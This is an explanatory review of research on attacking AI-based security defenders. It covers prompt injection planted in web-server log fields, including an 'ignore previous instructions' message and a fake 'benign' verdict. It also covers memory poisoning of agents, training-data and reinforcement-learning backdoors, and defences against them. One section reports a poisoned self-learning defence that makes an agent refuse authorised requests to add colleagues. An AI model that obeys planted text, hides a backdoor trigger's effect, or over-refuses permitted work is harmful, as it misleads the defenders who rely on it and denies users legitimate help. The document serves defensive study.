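An attacker controls much of what a web server records about a visit, including the page requested, the browser name and any username tried at the login screen. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) wrote messages addressed to a language model in these fields, then had the model read the logs as a security analyst would. They assume the attacker has no password and knows only that some model will read the logs.

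They tried four kinds of message: an instruction to ignore previous instructions, a claim that the security team had approved the entry, text that imitated the log's formatting with a fake end-of-log marker and a verdict of "benign", and instructions made to look like encoded text. The model's task was to label each entry, summarise the incident or recommend a response. Combining the four kinds of message with the three tasks and four levels of defence gave 48 conditions, each with 200 synthetic logs, 120 of them malicious.

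The "naive" set-up pastes the log into the prompt without precautions. The "structured" one wraps each field in tags and tells the model that the contents are untrusted. The "sanitised" one adds a filter that blanks out suspicious phrases. The "constrained" one combines the structured prompt with a short list of permitted answers. The table gives the percentage of malicious logs on which the attack worked, first averaged over the four messages and then for the most successful message.

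| Defence | Labels: average | Labels: best attack | Summaries: average | Summaries: best attack | Responses: average | Responses: best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 21 | 68 | 38 | 96 | 21 | 39 |
| Structured | 8 | 17 | 31 | 75 | 13 | 37 |
| Sanitised | 11 | 22 | 19 | 35 | 9 | 21 |
| Constrained | 12 | 33 | 16 | 38 | 8 | 20 |

Summarisation was the most vulnerable task, and the naive set-up, which took no precautions, gave the least protection. In that set-up, the fake verdict spoiled 96 per cent of summaries, mostly by making the model leave out the attack or play it down. Pandey and Bhujang counted none of these summaries as calling the log benign outright, although the one example they print does.

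The averages overstate how well the defences work, because they include two of the four messages that rarely or never worked, which an attacker would not use. Adding precautions also sometimes made things worse. The false claim of approval fooled the labelling model 15 per cent of the time with the structured prompt, but 33 per cent when the answers were also constrained. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that having to choose between two labels pushed the model towards "benign", but the defence they describe allows three, including "suspicious".

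All these results come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that newer models have long surpassed. Pandey and Bhujang show how quickly such findings go out of date. Their simulated analyst, built from earlier research, predicted that telling a naive classifier to ignore its instructions would work 92 per cent of the time, but the attack never worked on the real model.

The model in these tests kept no memory, so it would have read the next clean log normally.

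### Getting false entries into memory

Research on poisoning agents' memories largely begins with AgentPoison, which Chen, Xiang and colleagues published in 2024. The attacker creates a backdoor stored as text by writing malicious examples directly into an agent's memory, designed so that a trigger in a later request makes the agent retrieve them. Sharma (2026) reports in *SMSR* that the attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time with a single poisoned entry among 23,000.

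MINJA, an attack that Dong, Xu and colleagues published in 2025, removed the need for direct access to the agent's memory. An attacker with ordinary user access asks questions that lead the agent to write the false record itself. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a version aimed at hospital records. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a note that A's data has moved to patient B's file. The agent looks up B and stores an example of answering a question about A with B's data. The attacker repeats the question with a shorter note each time, until the stored entry looks ordinary. A doctor who later asks about A may get B's history. In their original tests of MINJA, Dong, Xu and colleagues reported that over 95 per cent of injections succeeded and about 70 per cent of attacks changed the later answer.

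This works only if users share a memory. A security team may well share one, but an outside intruder normally cannot query the team's assistant. The intruder can still send material that the assistant reads. Dash and colleagues list four ways such material can enter memory. The agent may follow an instruction to remember something, or save a passage without being told to. It may also include the text when it summarizes a long session or turns a finished task into a reusable procedure.

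One study tested two general-purpose assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes, on 3,240 cases with hostile text in web pages, e-mails, files and other outside material. Hermes saved the hostile content in 67 per cent of cases and OpenClaw in 34 per cent. Once saved, the content influenced a later session 65 per cent of the time in Hermes and 17 per cent in OpenClaw. Multiplying these averages gives an overall attack success rate of roughly 43 per cent for Hermes and 6 per cent for OpenClaw.

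Both assistants ran on the same language model, so the gap comes from the software around it. Hermes saves to memory more freely and loads that memory into every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model decides to. An operator can therefore reduce the risk without changing the model, but the assistant will remember less.

Filters for prompt injection protect poorly here because they are designed to detect instructions. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tried caught 84 per cent of attacks that contained explicit commands or other telltale patterns, but only 43 per cent of those written as plain facts or records of past work. A false note that a range of internet addresses belongs to the company's auditors contains no command, but could stop a defender from investigating a scan from those addresses.

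### Why a fuller memory can help

MINJA's high success rates came from tests in which the agent's memory held little else. Sunil and colleagues repeated the attack on an empty memory and then on one that already held six correct entries, two of them about the targeted patient. The success rate fell from 62 per cent to 6.67 per cent with GPT-4o-mini, and from 52.94 per cent to zero with Llama-3.1-8B.

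The agent retrieved only the three entries whose wording was closest to the new question. With GPT-4o-mini, these were now usually correct entries about the same patient rather than the false ones. With Llama, the agent still retrieved the false entries almost every time, but it apparently followed the correct examples retrieved with them.

The attack's success rate rose to 38 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 27 per cent for Llama when the agent retrieved ten memory entries instead of three. The memory in that test held six correct entries and up to four from the attack, so the agent may have retrieved all of them.

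Sunil and colleagues argue that real systems with millions of records would be much harder to poison. But the agent's two correct entries about the targeted patient protected it because they resembled the question, and a million notes about other patients would not have. A network defender may have thousands of notes about failed logins and none about an unusual alert on a factory controller, so its memory is practically empty for that alert.

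In a later experiment, described in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) gave five kinds of agent the memory of a simulated working week and then sent them malicious e-mails and calendar invitations. The agents saved about 98 per cent of the attacks to memory, and about 60 per cent of the attacks later changed what an agent did. In one example, an e-mail claims that a colleague has a new address, and the agent later sends that colleague's mail to the attacker.

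The difference probably comes from the kind of information each attack planted. Sunil and colleagues' agent had correct examples to copy. Correct older entries offer little protection against a false change of address, because a new address is supposed to replace the old one. Torres and colleagues' attackers can also adjust the wording of an e-mail until it resembles the requests they expect the user to make. Many facts that a network defender stores, such as which machines run backups or which staff are on call, can change just as an address can.

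### Filters, signatures and random samples

A defender could check each entry before saving it to memory. Sunil and colleagues had a model score how trustworthy each entry was. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 entries, which left the memory empty. Gemini-2.0-Flash accepted 82 of 151, each with the highest possible score, and 54 of the 82 were malicious.

Torres and colleagues use more explicit criteria. In the middle one of their three policies, a language model rates each entry from 0 to 1 for usefulness in future tasks, trustworthiness, origin and type. The program then calculates:

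usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The program saves the entry if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1 and an untrusted e-mail has an origin score of 0.2, so an instruction in an untrusted e-mail has a vulnerability of 0.8 and the program rejects it. Contact details have a type score of only 0.1, so their vulnerability in the same e-mail is 0.08. If the model considers a new address essential for future tasks, usefulness is at least 0.6 even with no trust, and the program would save a forged change of address. Plain facts have a type score of 0, so they always pass the vulnerability test.

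The strictest policy rejects entries that could change the agent's behaviour, and a separate check can screen memories again when the agent retrieves them. Torres and colleagues report that their system as a whole greatly reduced attacks with little loss of usefulness.

Sharma argues that no fixed filter that judges only an entry's content can guarantee safety, because an attacker can always write a plausible false statement that passes it. His system, SMSR, checks where an entry came from. When the agent writes an entry, the server attaches a code calculated from the text and a secret key, and it ignores entries without a valid code. In tests on invented company policies, this reduced the success rate of entries inserted directly into the database from 93–100 per cent to zero. It would stop an AgentPoison attacker who can write to the database but does not have the key.

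Signatures do not stop MINJA, because the agent writes the false entry itself and the server signs it. To counter this attack, SMSR retrieves 20 signed entries, picks five at random and has the model answer from those. It does this five times, and a judge model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither. The most common label determines which answer the user gets.

If one of the 20 entries is false, a random five will include it a quarter of the time. The false answer can win a majority only if at least three of the five samples include the entry, which happens with probability:

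10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104

SMSR therefore guarantees that one false entry will produce a malicious majority at most 10.4 per cent of the time, even if the model follows that entry whenever it appears in the input. In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time. The random sampling also reduced the share of ordinary questions answered correctly from 90 to 85 per cent.

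The guarantee weakens quickly with more false entries. The limit is 40.2 per cent with two and 68.4 per cent with three. An attacker who can get one entry into the memory can probably get three in, and the operator does not know how many there are. The vote also depends on the judge. Each of Sharma's test scenarios specified the correct and malicious answers in advance, but nobody has those answers during a live incident. The certificate provides a known worst case, but an earlier defence with no guarantee had a slightly lower rate in the same test, at 3.8 per cent.

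After an attack succeeds, the operator has to find the memory entries responsible. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) replays the harmful case repeatedly, leaving out a different retrieved entry each time to see whether the harm disappears. It also searches for entries that contradict similar ones. Against the MINJA attack, removing the most suspicious entries cut attack success on a question-answering task with GPT-4o from 70 per cent to zero, while deleting the same number at random resulted in 74 per cent. The audit can begin only after someone notices the harm, and its replay test is weaker when several false entries support each other, because leaving out one changes nothing.

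### A rule learned from a real attack

All these defences look for false entries. Even without any false entries, a defender can harm itself with a rule it writes after a real attack. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) presents SED, a system that writes rules in response to attacks. SED protects tool-using AI agents rather than computer networks, but it learns from incidents much as a network defender could.

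After an agent finishes a task, SED uses a language model to check the full record of the agent's actions for harm. If the model finds any, SED writes a rule that states when it applies, what to look for and how to respond. SED stores the rule in a tree, with general rules above specific ones. For each new task, it gives the agent the three most relevant rules, or fewer if the tree is small, along with the general rules above them. On AgentDojo, a public test that hides instructions in the material an agent reads, SED cut the attack success rate from 49 to 0.42 per cent, and the agent completed as many ordinary tasks as before.

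Le and colleagues warned that SED might accumulate rules that are too strict, and they measured the effect on another test. After they gave the agent 14 rules that SED had learned from 11 harmful episodes, it refused 5.1 per cent of legitimate tasks, up from none.

In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (November 2026), Noor and Jiang caused this failure deliberately. Their protected agent, a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model, worked in AgentDojo's simulation of the chat service Slack. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted as SED's judge and wrote its rules. The published SED code for AgentDojo uses the benchmark's answer key to decide which episodes to learn from. Noor and Jiang used the judge's verdict instead, because a deployed system would have no answer key.

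The attack takes one episode. The attacker hides an instruction in material the agent will read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeys, and the judge correctly marks the episode as harmful. SED often then writes a rule that treats membership changes in general as dangerous, when it should learn to reject only those requested by untrusted material. When an authorised user later asks the agent to add a colleague, it refuses.

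Noor and Jiang compared this with an SED memory that had learned from an ordinary injection attack but not from the one about membership. They ran each version ten times on five legitimate requests to add or invite people and four unrelated tasks, with SED's learning turned off. The agent completed all 50 legitimate requests without the poisoned episode but only 18 (36 per cent) with it, and every run with the episode included at least one refusal. In a second batch, it completed 52 per cent.

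The agent still completed every unrelated task. The poisoned defence also blocked all 60 attempts at the original kind of injection, which had succeeded six times out of six against an agent with no rules, so a test that measured only security would have shown no fault. This resembles the allergy attacks that made signature generators block legitimate traffic. However, SED's judge labelled the episode correctly, and the mistake came only when SED generalised from it.

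More poisoned episodes did not broaden the rule. After further harmless use, the success rate recovered to between 60 and 65 per cent, but SED never deleted the rule, and requests to add several people at once were still affected. Similarly, an intruder might misuse a remote administration tool once and cause a network defender to learn a rule that locks out the company's own administrators.

The attack depends on the first injection succeeding. In a separate check, Nemotron followed hidden instructions in 15 of 16 attempts and gpt-oss-120b in 13 of 16. Poisoning also made gpt-oss-120b refuse legitimate requests, though less consistently. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 followed the hidden instructions in none of 16 attempts, so SED had nothing to learn from. Noor and Jiang say that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also resisted in both the Slack and banking settings, but they report a figure only for banking, again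 none of 16. A model with that result could still follow hidden instructions nearly 20 per cent of the time, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

More direct attacks on SED all failed. They included hiding commands in the text of a rule, flooding the memory with other entries, splitting a harmful act into innocent-looking steps, and faking evidence of harm to fool the judge. These tests were small, with ten cases of faked evidence and only three of split acts.

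SED can also learn bad rules without an attacker. Its judge sometimes marked harmless but sensitive actions, such as adding an internal colleague, as attacks, and SED then wrote rules against them. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens. Le and colleagues had similarly seen a judge flag legitimate tasks that involved suspicious steps.

### Narrowing the rule

Noor and Jiang tried two remedies. One came from *Membrane* (2026), a defence that pairs each description of an attack with a description of similar but safe behaviour. They gave SED's rule writer a legitimate membership request alongside the attack so that it could distinguish the two.

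The other was an automatic check that runs before SED saves a rule. A model invents eight legitimate requests of the same kind, and the program tests whether the rule would block them. It also checks whether the rule distinguishes between a user's own request and one from outside material. If the rule is too broad, SED can rewrite it up to twice, and the new version must still catch the original attack.

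| Version of SED | Nemotron: legitimate requests completed | gpt-oss-120b: legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no remedy | 52% | 44% |
| With a safe example | 82% | 72% |
| With the automatic check | 88% | 60% |

The gpt-oss-120b figures cover only the two tasks the model could do reliably without poisoning. Both remedies blocked every injection in the tests, and neither was clearly better overall. The safe example helped mainly with requests that resembled it. With Nemotron, seven of the nine remaining failures involved adding several people at once. The automatic check handled those requests correctly in eight of ten runs.

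With the automatic check, 24 of the 25 rules that SED proposed ended up narrow enough, but five of the ten Nemotron runs still refused something. Noor and Jiang found that the agent sometimes refused a user's own request even though the rule correctly exempted it. Before saving a rule, an operator would therefore have to check its text and also run the agent with it on legitimate work.

Noor and Jiang attacked only SED, so their results may not apply to other defences. But some others could overgeneralise for a similar reason. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes a system that also writes rules from its failures and instructs its rule writer to produce the smallest possible set of general principles. A short list of general rules is easier to store and covers more new attacks, but each rule is more likely to block legitimate work.

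### Poison in the model's training text

An operator can delete a bad note or rule, but a backdoor in the language model itself would remain, because it is in the parameters. Companies train these models on huge amounts of internet text, and anyone can publish a web page that might end up in the training data.

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and added documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by random text. About 250 of these documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poison made up about 0.00016 per cent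 of the training text. The poisoning rate is a misleading measure of an attacker's effort here, because adding clean text lowers the rate without making the attack harder.

The poisoned documents taught the model only to produce gibberish when the trigger phrase appeared. An intruder who put that phrase in a log could make a defender's summary unreadable, which an analyst would notice immediately. Calling a real intrusion harmless is a more complicated behaviour, and these training runs do not show whether 250 documents would be enough to teach it.

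## Detecting and removing backdoors from trained defenders

An operator can find and delete a defender's bad notes and rules by reading them, but nobody can spot a backdoor by reading parameters. To find one, the operator has to compare the defender with something trustworthy, such as the reward formula, clean observations or a second policy. The available comparisons depend on where the defender came from. A company that trained its own defender can check the training records, while one that downloaded a policy can only inspect the parameters and watch the policy run.

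### Training rewards

The simplest check needs only the lowest and highest rewards that the environment can give. Rathbun and colleagues describe a detector that flags any training reward outside that range. It raises no false alarms, because genuine rewards never fall outside the range, and it catches TrojDRL and SleeperNets when they use rewards that do. In CAGE Challenge 2, no genuine reward is above zero, so TrojDRL's bonus of +1 would expose the attack at the first poisoned step.

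Q-Incept keeps its false rewards within the range, so the check misses it. The range is also wide enough to allow large false rewards. One Impact lowers a CAGE reward by 10 points, so a false reward of −10 would pass, even though a strong defender loses only about 0.14 points on an average step.

A stricter auditor could recalculate every reward from the published formula, but an altered action and its altered reward can be consistent with each other. In the earlier CAGE example of Q-Incept, the attacker relabels Restore as Sleep and changes the reward from −1 to 0. If nothing on the network is compromised, 0 is the correct reward for Sleep, so the recalculation matches. Only the previous step looks wrong, because the attacker lowered its reward by 0.99 to compensate. Checking the records against a log of what the simulator did would work better.

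### Observations

Someone who downloads a trained policy never sees the rewards used to train it. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence for this user, who lacks the resources to retrain the policy and does not know whether it has a backdoor. The method, state sanitisation, cleans the policy's inputs without changing the policy itself.

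The user first runs the policy somewhere the attacker cannot show it the trigger, and keeps one clean observation from each episode. They then find the directions in which these observations vary most, much as the backbone detector that ANTIDOTE replaced found patterns in traffic. These directions make up the *safe subspace*. After deployment, the software projects each new observation onto this subspace before the policy receives it, which removes anything in a direction in which the clean observations did not vary.

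Suppose two sensors always give equal readings in the clean data. The safe subspace is then the line where they are equal, and projecting an observation onto it replaces both readings with their average. If a trigger changes readings of (5, 5) to (6, 4), the projection restores (5, 5), and the trigger never reaches the policy. If the trigger changes them to (6, 5), the projection gives (5.5, 5.5), so part of the trigger reaches the policy.

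Bharti and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward the user can lose. Compared with the best policy in a clean environment, the sanitised policy in the presence of the trigger loses at most:

L / (1 − γ)² × √(λ₍d+1₎ + … + λ₍D₎) + ε

γ is the discount factor, D is the number of inputs and d is the number of directions kept. Each λ is the variance of the clean data along a discarded direction, and L bounds how sharply the policy's action probabilities can change when the observation changes. The last term, ε, is the error from estimating the subspace from a limited sample, and halving it takes four times as many clean episodes. The limit holds with a probability the user chooses in advance, and a higher probability requires more episodes.

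The first term can be very large. With γ at 0.99, 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. If L is 1 and the discarded variances add up to 0.0001, the term comes to 100, which is the most any policy could earn when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the clean data hardly varies in the discarded directions. The required number of episodes also grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, so raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000.

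In practice, the method needed much less data than this when Bharti and colleagues tested it on two games. In a boxing game, the policy read 32 bytes of the game's memory, and the trigger wrote 255 into a byte that was otherwise always zero. Two dozen clean samples were enough to restore the agent's normal performance. In Breakout, where an observation has 28,224 pixel values, the method needed tens of thousands. The user also has to choose d well, because keeping too few directions discards information the policy needs and keeping too many lets the trigger through.

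Rathbun and colleagues tested sanitisation against Q-Incept in the Atari game Q\*bert. With a plain trigger, the defence cut the attack's success rate to 18 per cent while the agent still played well. When they designed the trigger with the defence in mind, every threshold for discarding directions either left the backdoor working or made the agent's performance collapse.

This result is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) also broke this assumption, using an *in-distribution* trigger made of things that normally appear in the environment. In Breakout, the trigger was a missing tile in a place where normal play could not remove one. Sanitisation did not help at any number of samples or directions tested.

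The choice of clean data causes a further problem on a network, because the data must exclude the trigger but include intrusions. If the operator collects observations on a quiet network, the alert bits are always zero, and the projection will later erase genuine alerts. If the data includes ordinary intrusions, every alert bit varies and the safe subspace covers them all. A trigger consisting of three simultaneous scans then passes through unchanged, even if that combination never occurred in the data, because the subspace cannot exclude a combination of directions that each vary. Sanitisation should, however, remove the trigger that Rathbun and colleagues used in CAGE, an extra input that is never true in clean data, though they report no test of this.

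*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies sanitisation to learned programs that control mobile-phone radio networks. It uses 2,048 clean states by default but reports full recovery with only eight. It still assumes that the trigger lies outside the safe subspace, so the eight-state result is little evidence about how the method handles triggers that look like normal radio traffic.

### Internal activations

A policy may process a trigger differently from other observations even if the trigger looks normal. Vyas and colleagues looked for this difference in a policy's activations, the numbers that its neurons output for each observation.

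Vyas and colleagues trained an agent to cross a small grid world without stepping into lava. Its backdoor made it walk into the lava when two strips of lava formed a cross. Without this trigger, it reached its goal about 95 per cent of the time, as did a clean agent. They then recorded 64 of the agent's neurons over 10,000 episodes without the trigger and found the range containing the middle 96 per cent of each neuron's activations. On average, about 2.6 of the 64 neurons fall outside their ranges at a clean step, so the detector raises an alarm only if the count exceeds a set number.

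The best version detected 92 per cent of episodes with the trigger and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of those without it. Its F1 score, which combines the share of triggers caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.94. The paper gives the detectors' best AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a triggered episode as more suspicious than a clean one, as 0.96 in the introduction but 0.98 in the results.

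These rates give an F1 score of 0.94 when half of all episodes contain the trigger. If one episode in 1,000 does, the detector correctly flags 0.92 episodes per 1,000 and wrongly flags about 30, so only 3 per cent of its alarms are genuine. The figures also come from the best of 720 combinations of ranges and alarm thresholds. An operator who has never seen the trigger could not identify that combination, although most of the nine sets of ranges had an AUC above 0.95.

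The experiment also doesn't establish that the detector responds to the backdoor itself. Vyas and colleagues compared the backdoored agent's neural activity when the cross was in view with its activity when the goal was in view. They don't report how a clean agent's neurons react to the cross, so the detector may partly be responding to an unusual scene. In a network defender, a new kind of intrusion might therefore also raise an alarm. Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a person after an alarm, which would be reasonable whether the cause was a backdoor trigger or a new intrusion.

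InfrectroRL edits a trained policy by changing only one neuron in each layer, so a detector that counts unusual neurons could miss it. If the detector raises an alarm only at ten such neurons, the backdoor could activate undetected. An operator could also look for neurons that never activate on clean data, but networks without backdoors can contain them too.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) checks each step separately, so it could in principle stop a bad action before the episode ends. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates how uncertain its predictions are. Uncertainty is usually highest for inputs unlike the training data, so high uncertainty suggests a trigger. In tests on games, 20,000 training examples gave a good balance between computation and accuracy.

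### Reconstructing the trigger and repairing the policy

After an alarm, the operator still has a backdoored policy. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tries to reconstruct the trigger and then train the policy to ignore it. The method needs the policy, a clean environment, and the value network, which estimates future rewards. It relies on the value network having also learned from the false rewards, as happens in most backdoor attacks. If the attacker gave the agent large rewards for obeying the trigger, the network will predict a high total reward whenever the trigger is present.

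BIRD therefore searches for a small change to the observations that makes the predicted reward as high as possible. It then adds this change at every step and measures what the policy really earns. The test for a backdoor is:

(return with the change − return without it) / largest possible difference in return ≤ −0.9

Suppose an agent normally scores 445 points in a game but only 33 with the reconstructed trigger, and could lose at most 450. Dividing the change in score, −412, by 450 gives −0.92, so BIRD reports a backdoor. A clean agent should get a result near zero or above.

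This threshold suits backdoors that ruin the agent's performance completely. A CAGE defender that ignores one enterprise server under an intruder's control loses 1.1 points per step, or 110 over 100 steps. It would lose 1,000 points from an Impact at every step, and even dividing by that as the largest possible difference gives only −0.11. BIRD would therefore pass the policy even with a perfectly reconstructed trigger. Chen and colleagues advise using a different threshold for agents that perform poorly to begin with, but they don't address backdoors that do limited damage.

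The search may also fail to find the trigger. In the earlier example, where continuing normally is worth 9, SleeperNets makes the triggered state worth exactly 1, so a search for the highest value would move away from the trigger. Under Q-Incept, the triggered state is worth 10, which is so close to 9 that the search has little difference to detect. BIRD also favours changes that form a small, dense patch. This suits images, but neighbouring bits in a CAGE observation may describe unrelated machines.

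Chen and colleagues first tried to repair the policy by retraining it on observations that contained the reconstructed trigger. The policy learned to ignore the reconstruction, but the real trigger often still worked, and normal performance tended to drop. They therefore reset the neurons that respond most strongly to the reconstruction, since the real trigger probably activates many of the same ones. They also added a penalty for losing normal performance.

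SHINE, which Yuan and colleagues published in 2024, also reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy. It looks for the trigger in recorded episodes, using explanation methods like those Severi and colleagues used to attack malware classifiers. The recordings must include times when the trigger was present, so SHINE is more useful after an attack than before deployment.

*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods with sanitisation and its own defence. The table gives the average Breakout score and the win rate in simulated sumo wrestling when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the undefended agents scored 445.3 in Breakout and won 33.0 per cent of sumo matches. The recovery column covers attacks that, like Q-Incept, keep rewards within their normal range. A recovery value of 1 means that performance fully returned to normal. Time includes preparation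 and 1,000 episodes of play.

| Defence | Breakout score | Sumo wins, % | Recovery, limited rewards | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 15.9 | – | 14 minutes |
| Further training | 309.0 | 27.8 | – | – |
| Sanitisation | 220.7 | – | – | 2.2 hours |
| BIRD | 404.0 | 29.3 | 0.64 | 1.3 hours |
| SHINE | 570.9 | 35.8 | 0.72 | 6.8 hours |
| BehaviorGuard | 517.8 | 36.6 | 1.09 | 35 minutes |

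BIRD and SHINE both worked well against ordinary attacks but lost much of their advantage when the attacker kept rewards within the normal range. Rathbun and colleagues had argued that defences like BIRD would fail against Q-Incept, but the only defence they describe testing against it is sanitisation.

The comparison needs some caution because Yu and colleagues were testing competitors to their own method. They used ten episodes of at most 2,000 steps to prepare sanitisation for the timing test. If they used the same ten for the scores, sanitisation had at most 20,000 closely related observations, while Bharti and colleagues used up to 36,864 for Breakout. The limited data could explain why sanitisation also halved the agent's score when there was no trigger.

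### Behaviour alone

BehaviorGuard needs neither rewards nor a reconstructed trigger. It compares the policy's action probabilities with their averages in clean runs:

drift = ½ × sum over all actions of ((probability now − clean average) / clean standard deviation)²

Suppose a defender has only two actions, Sleep and Restore. In clean runs, its probability of choosing Sleep averages 0.1, and the probability of each action has a standard deviation of 0.1. At a step where the probability of Sleep is 0.2, both probabilities are one standard deviation from their averages, so the drift is 1. If a trigger raises the probability of Sleep to 0.6, both are five standard deviations away, and the drift is 25.

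Yu and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 5 per cent of clean steps exceed it. After five high readings in a row, BehaviorGuard starts replacing about half of the policy's actions with the most common action at the same point in clean runs.

This may work in a video game that follows a similar course each time. A network defender has to respond to whichever machine the intruder has reached, so the most common action at step 40 in past runs may be to restore a machine that is now healthy. A working defender also changes its behaviour sharply during a real attack. If it normally sleeps, a series of Restore commands produces high drift, and BehaviorGuard could start overriding them when they are needed. An intruder who uses a trigger usually gets at least four steps before BehaviorGuard can intervene.

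Yu and colleagues also claim that backdoored policies drift even when the trigger is absent, which would let a buyer test a policy before using it. But in Breakout, the drift scores of backdoored policies were more spread out than those of clean ones, while in sumo they were unusually concentrated. A network defender faces an opponent, as in sumo, but chooses actions from a list, as in Breakout, so it isn't clear which pattern to look for. Yu and colleagues leave attackers who deliberately minimise drift to future work.

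The operator can search for a trigger instead of waiting for one. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this for competitive games, where an opponent's moves are the trigger. It trains an opponent to find moves after which the agent's rewards fall sharply, then retrains the agent to stop reacting to them. The paper's 2022 version acknowledges that the method is sensitive to attackers who adapt to it, but argues that adapting would make the backdoor weaker and easier to notice. The 2026 defence *Plan2Cleanse* uses Monte-Carlo planning, which simulates many possible futures.

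A security team could train a simulated intruder in the same way and reward it for making the defender fail. This would probably also expose ordinary weaknesses, as the attack plans in *Trident* did in defenders with no known backdoor. The team might not be able to tell these weaknesses from backdoors, but both need fixing.

All these defences have been easier to study in games than on networks. Vyas and colleagues ran their tests in Breakout and the lava world, even though Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, funded them through its programme on autonomous cyber defence. ORAN-DEFEND comes closest to network defence, since it protects programs that manage a communications network. There appears to be no published test of sanitisation, activation detectors, BIRD, SHINE or BehaviorGuard in CAGE or a similar cyber gym.

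### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Even better tests may miss some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no practical test will find, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Their two constructions are both for classifiers.

The first works with any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which let computers check that a software update comes from its maker. The attacker adds a hidden component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, and changes the output if it is. Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the clean and backdoored models differ. The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist, an assumption that much of internet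 security also depends on. An inspector who can read the parameters might still notice the component.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. The attacker trains the model normally but secretly replaces some of the random numbers used in training with numbers that contain a hidden pattern. The result covers only simple models with a layer of randomly chosen features. For one type, the proof assumes that no computer can solve a noisy pattern-finding problem called continuous learning with errors in a reasonable time. For another, it assumes the same about a version of principal component analysis in which the hidden pattern involves only a few of the inputs.

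A policy is also a function from inputs to outputs, so the first construction should work on policies too. But the trigger has to contain a signature, and signatures in common use are hundreds of bits long. A CAGE observation has 52 bits, which is too few to hold such a signature, and an intruder controls only some of them. A computer that checked a billion observations per second could try all the possible ones in 52 days, though somebody would still have to decide which of the defender's actions were wrong. A defender that reads raw logs is more exposed, because an intruder can write a signature into a username or web address.

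The theorems don't imply that all backdoors are undetectable, and the second does not cover policies trained with PPO or DQN. Both theorems concern tests by someone who doesn't have the trigger. Once an intruder uses the trigger, the model's output changes, and an operator may be able to detect the change. An operator can also sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, for example by discarding the policy and training another.

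### Retraining, records and a second policy

Much of this research assumes that retraining is impractical for the user. That is reasonable for a self-driving car, but less so for the network defenders in published experiments. Bates and colleagues trained 50 CAGE agents for one comparison, each for 2.5 million steps. At 1,000 steps per second, roughly the speed of Rathbun and colleagues' desktop computer in Q\*bert, training one agent would take about 42 minutes. Training would take longer with a slower simulator or a larger network, but an operator with a trustworthy simulator may find it easier to train a new policy than to prove that a downloaded one is safe.

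An operator who retrains a defender to remove a backdoor has to start from new parameters. In Yu and colleagues' tests, further training of backdoored agents raised their Pong score with the trigger present only from 2.1 to 3.0, compared with 16.9 without the trigger. The simulator, the training opponents and the software also have to be clean, because a malicious library can reintroduce the backdoor.

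Finding trustworthy data is the hard part with a detector that learns from live traffic. The operator has to use data from before the poisoning began, but may not know when that was. Discarding the last six months of data, for example, also discards what the detector learned about new attacks in that time.

Provenance records list where each example, opponent, library and policy came from, with a cryptographic fingerprint of each that reveals any later change. If a supplier is found to be malicious, the operator can remove that supplier's contributions and retrain on the rest. If the records also include the random numbers used in training, someone else can repeat the run and check that it produces the same policy. This would expose an attacker who substituted a different policy or, if the operator supplied the random numbers, one who used Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction. But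 graphics processors do not always give the same results twice, so an exact repeat may require slower settings.

Storing a simulated defender's records costs little. One CAGE record, with two observations, an action and a reward, fits into about 18 bytes, so a run of 2.5 million steps takes 45 megabytes. Months of raw traffic from a large company would take far more. The larger expense is keeping the records on a separate machine with separate credentials and paying someone to check them.

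Provenance also cannot establish that data is true. A compromised machine can send false readings with a valid fingerprint. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, everything the victim recorded really happened. Provenance records would identify the opponent that the experience came from, but the operator would still have to work out that the opponent was malicious.

An operator who cannot verify any one policy can train or buy several from independent sources and compare their actions. The operator doesn't need to know anything about the trigger, and the comparison could expose even a backdoor that testing cannot find, because two unrelated attackers are unlikely to have chosen the same trigger. For example, when an intruder uses the trigger, the backdoored policy might take no action while the others restore the server.

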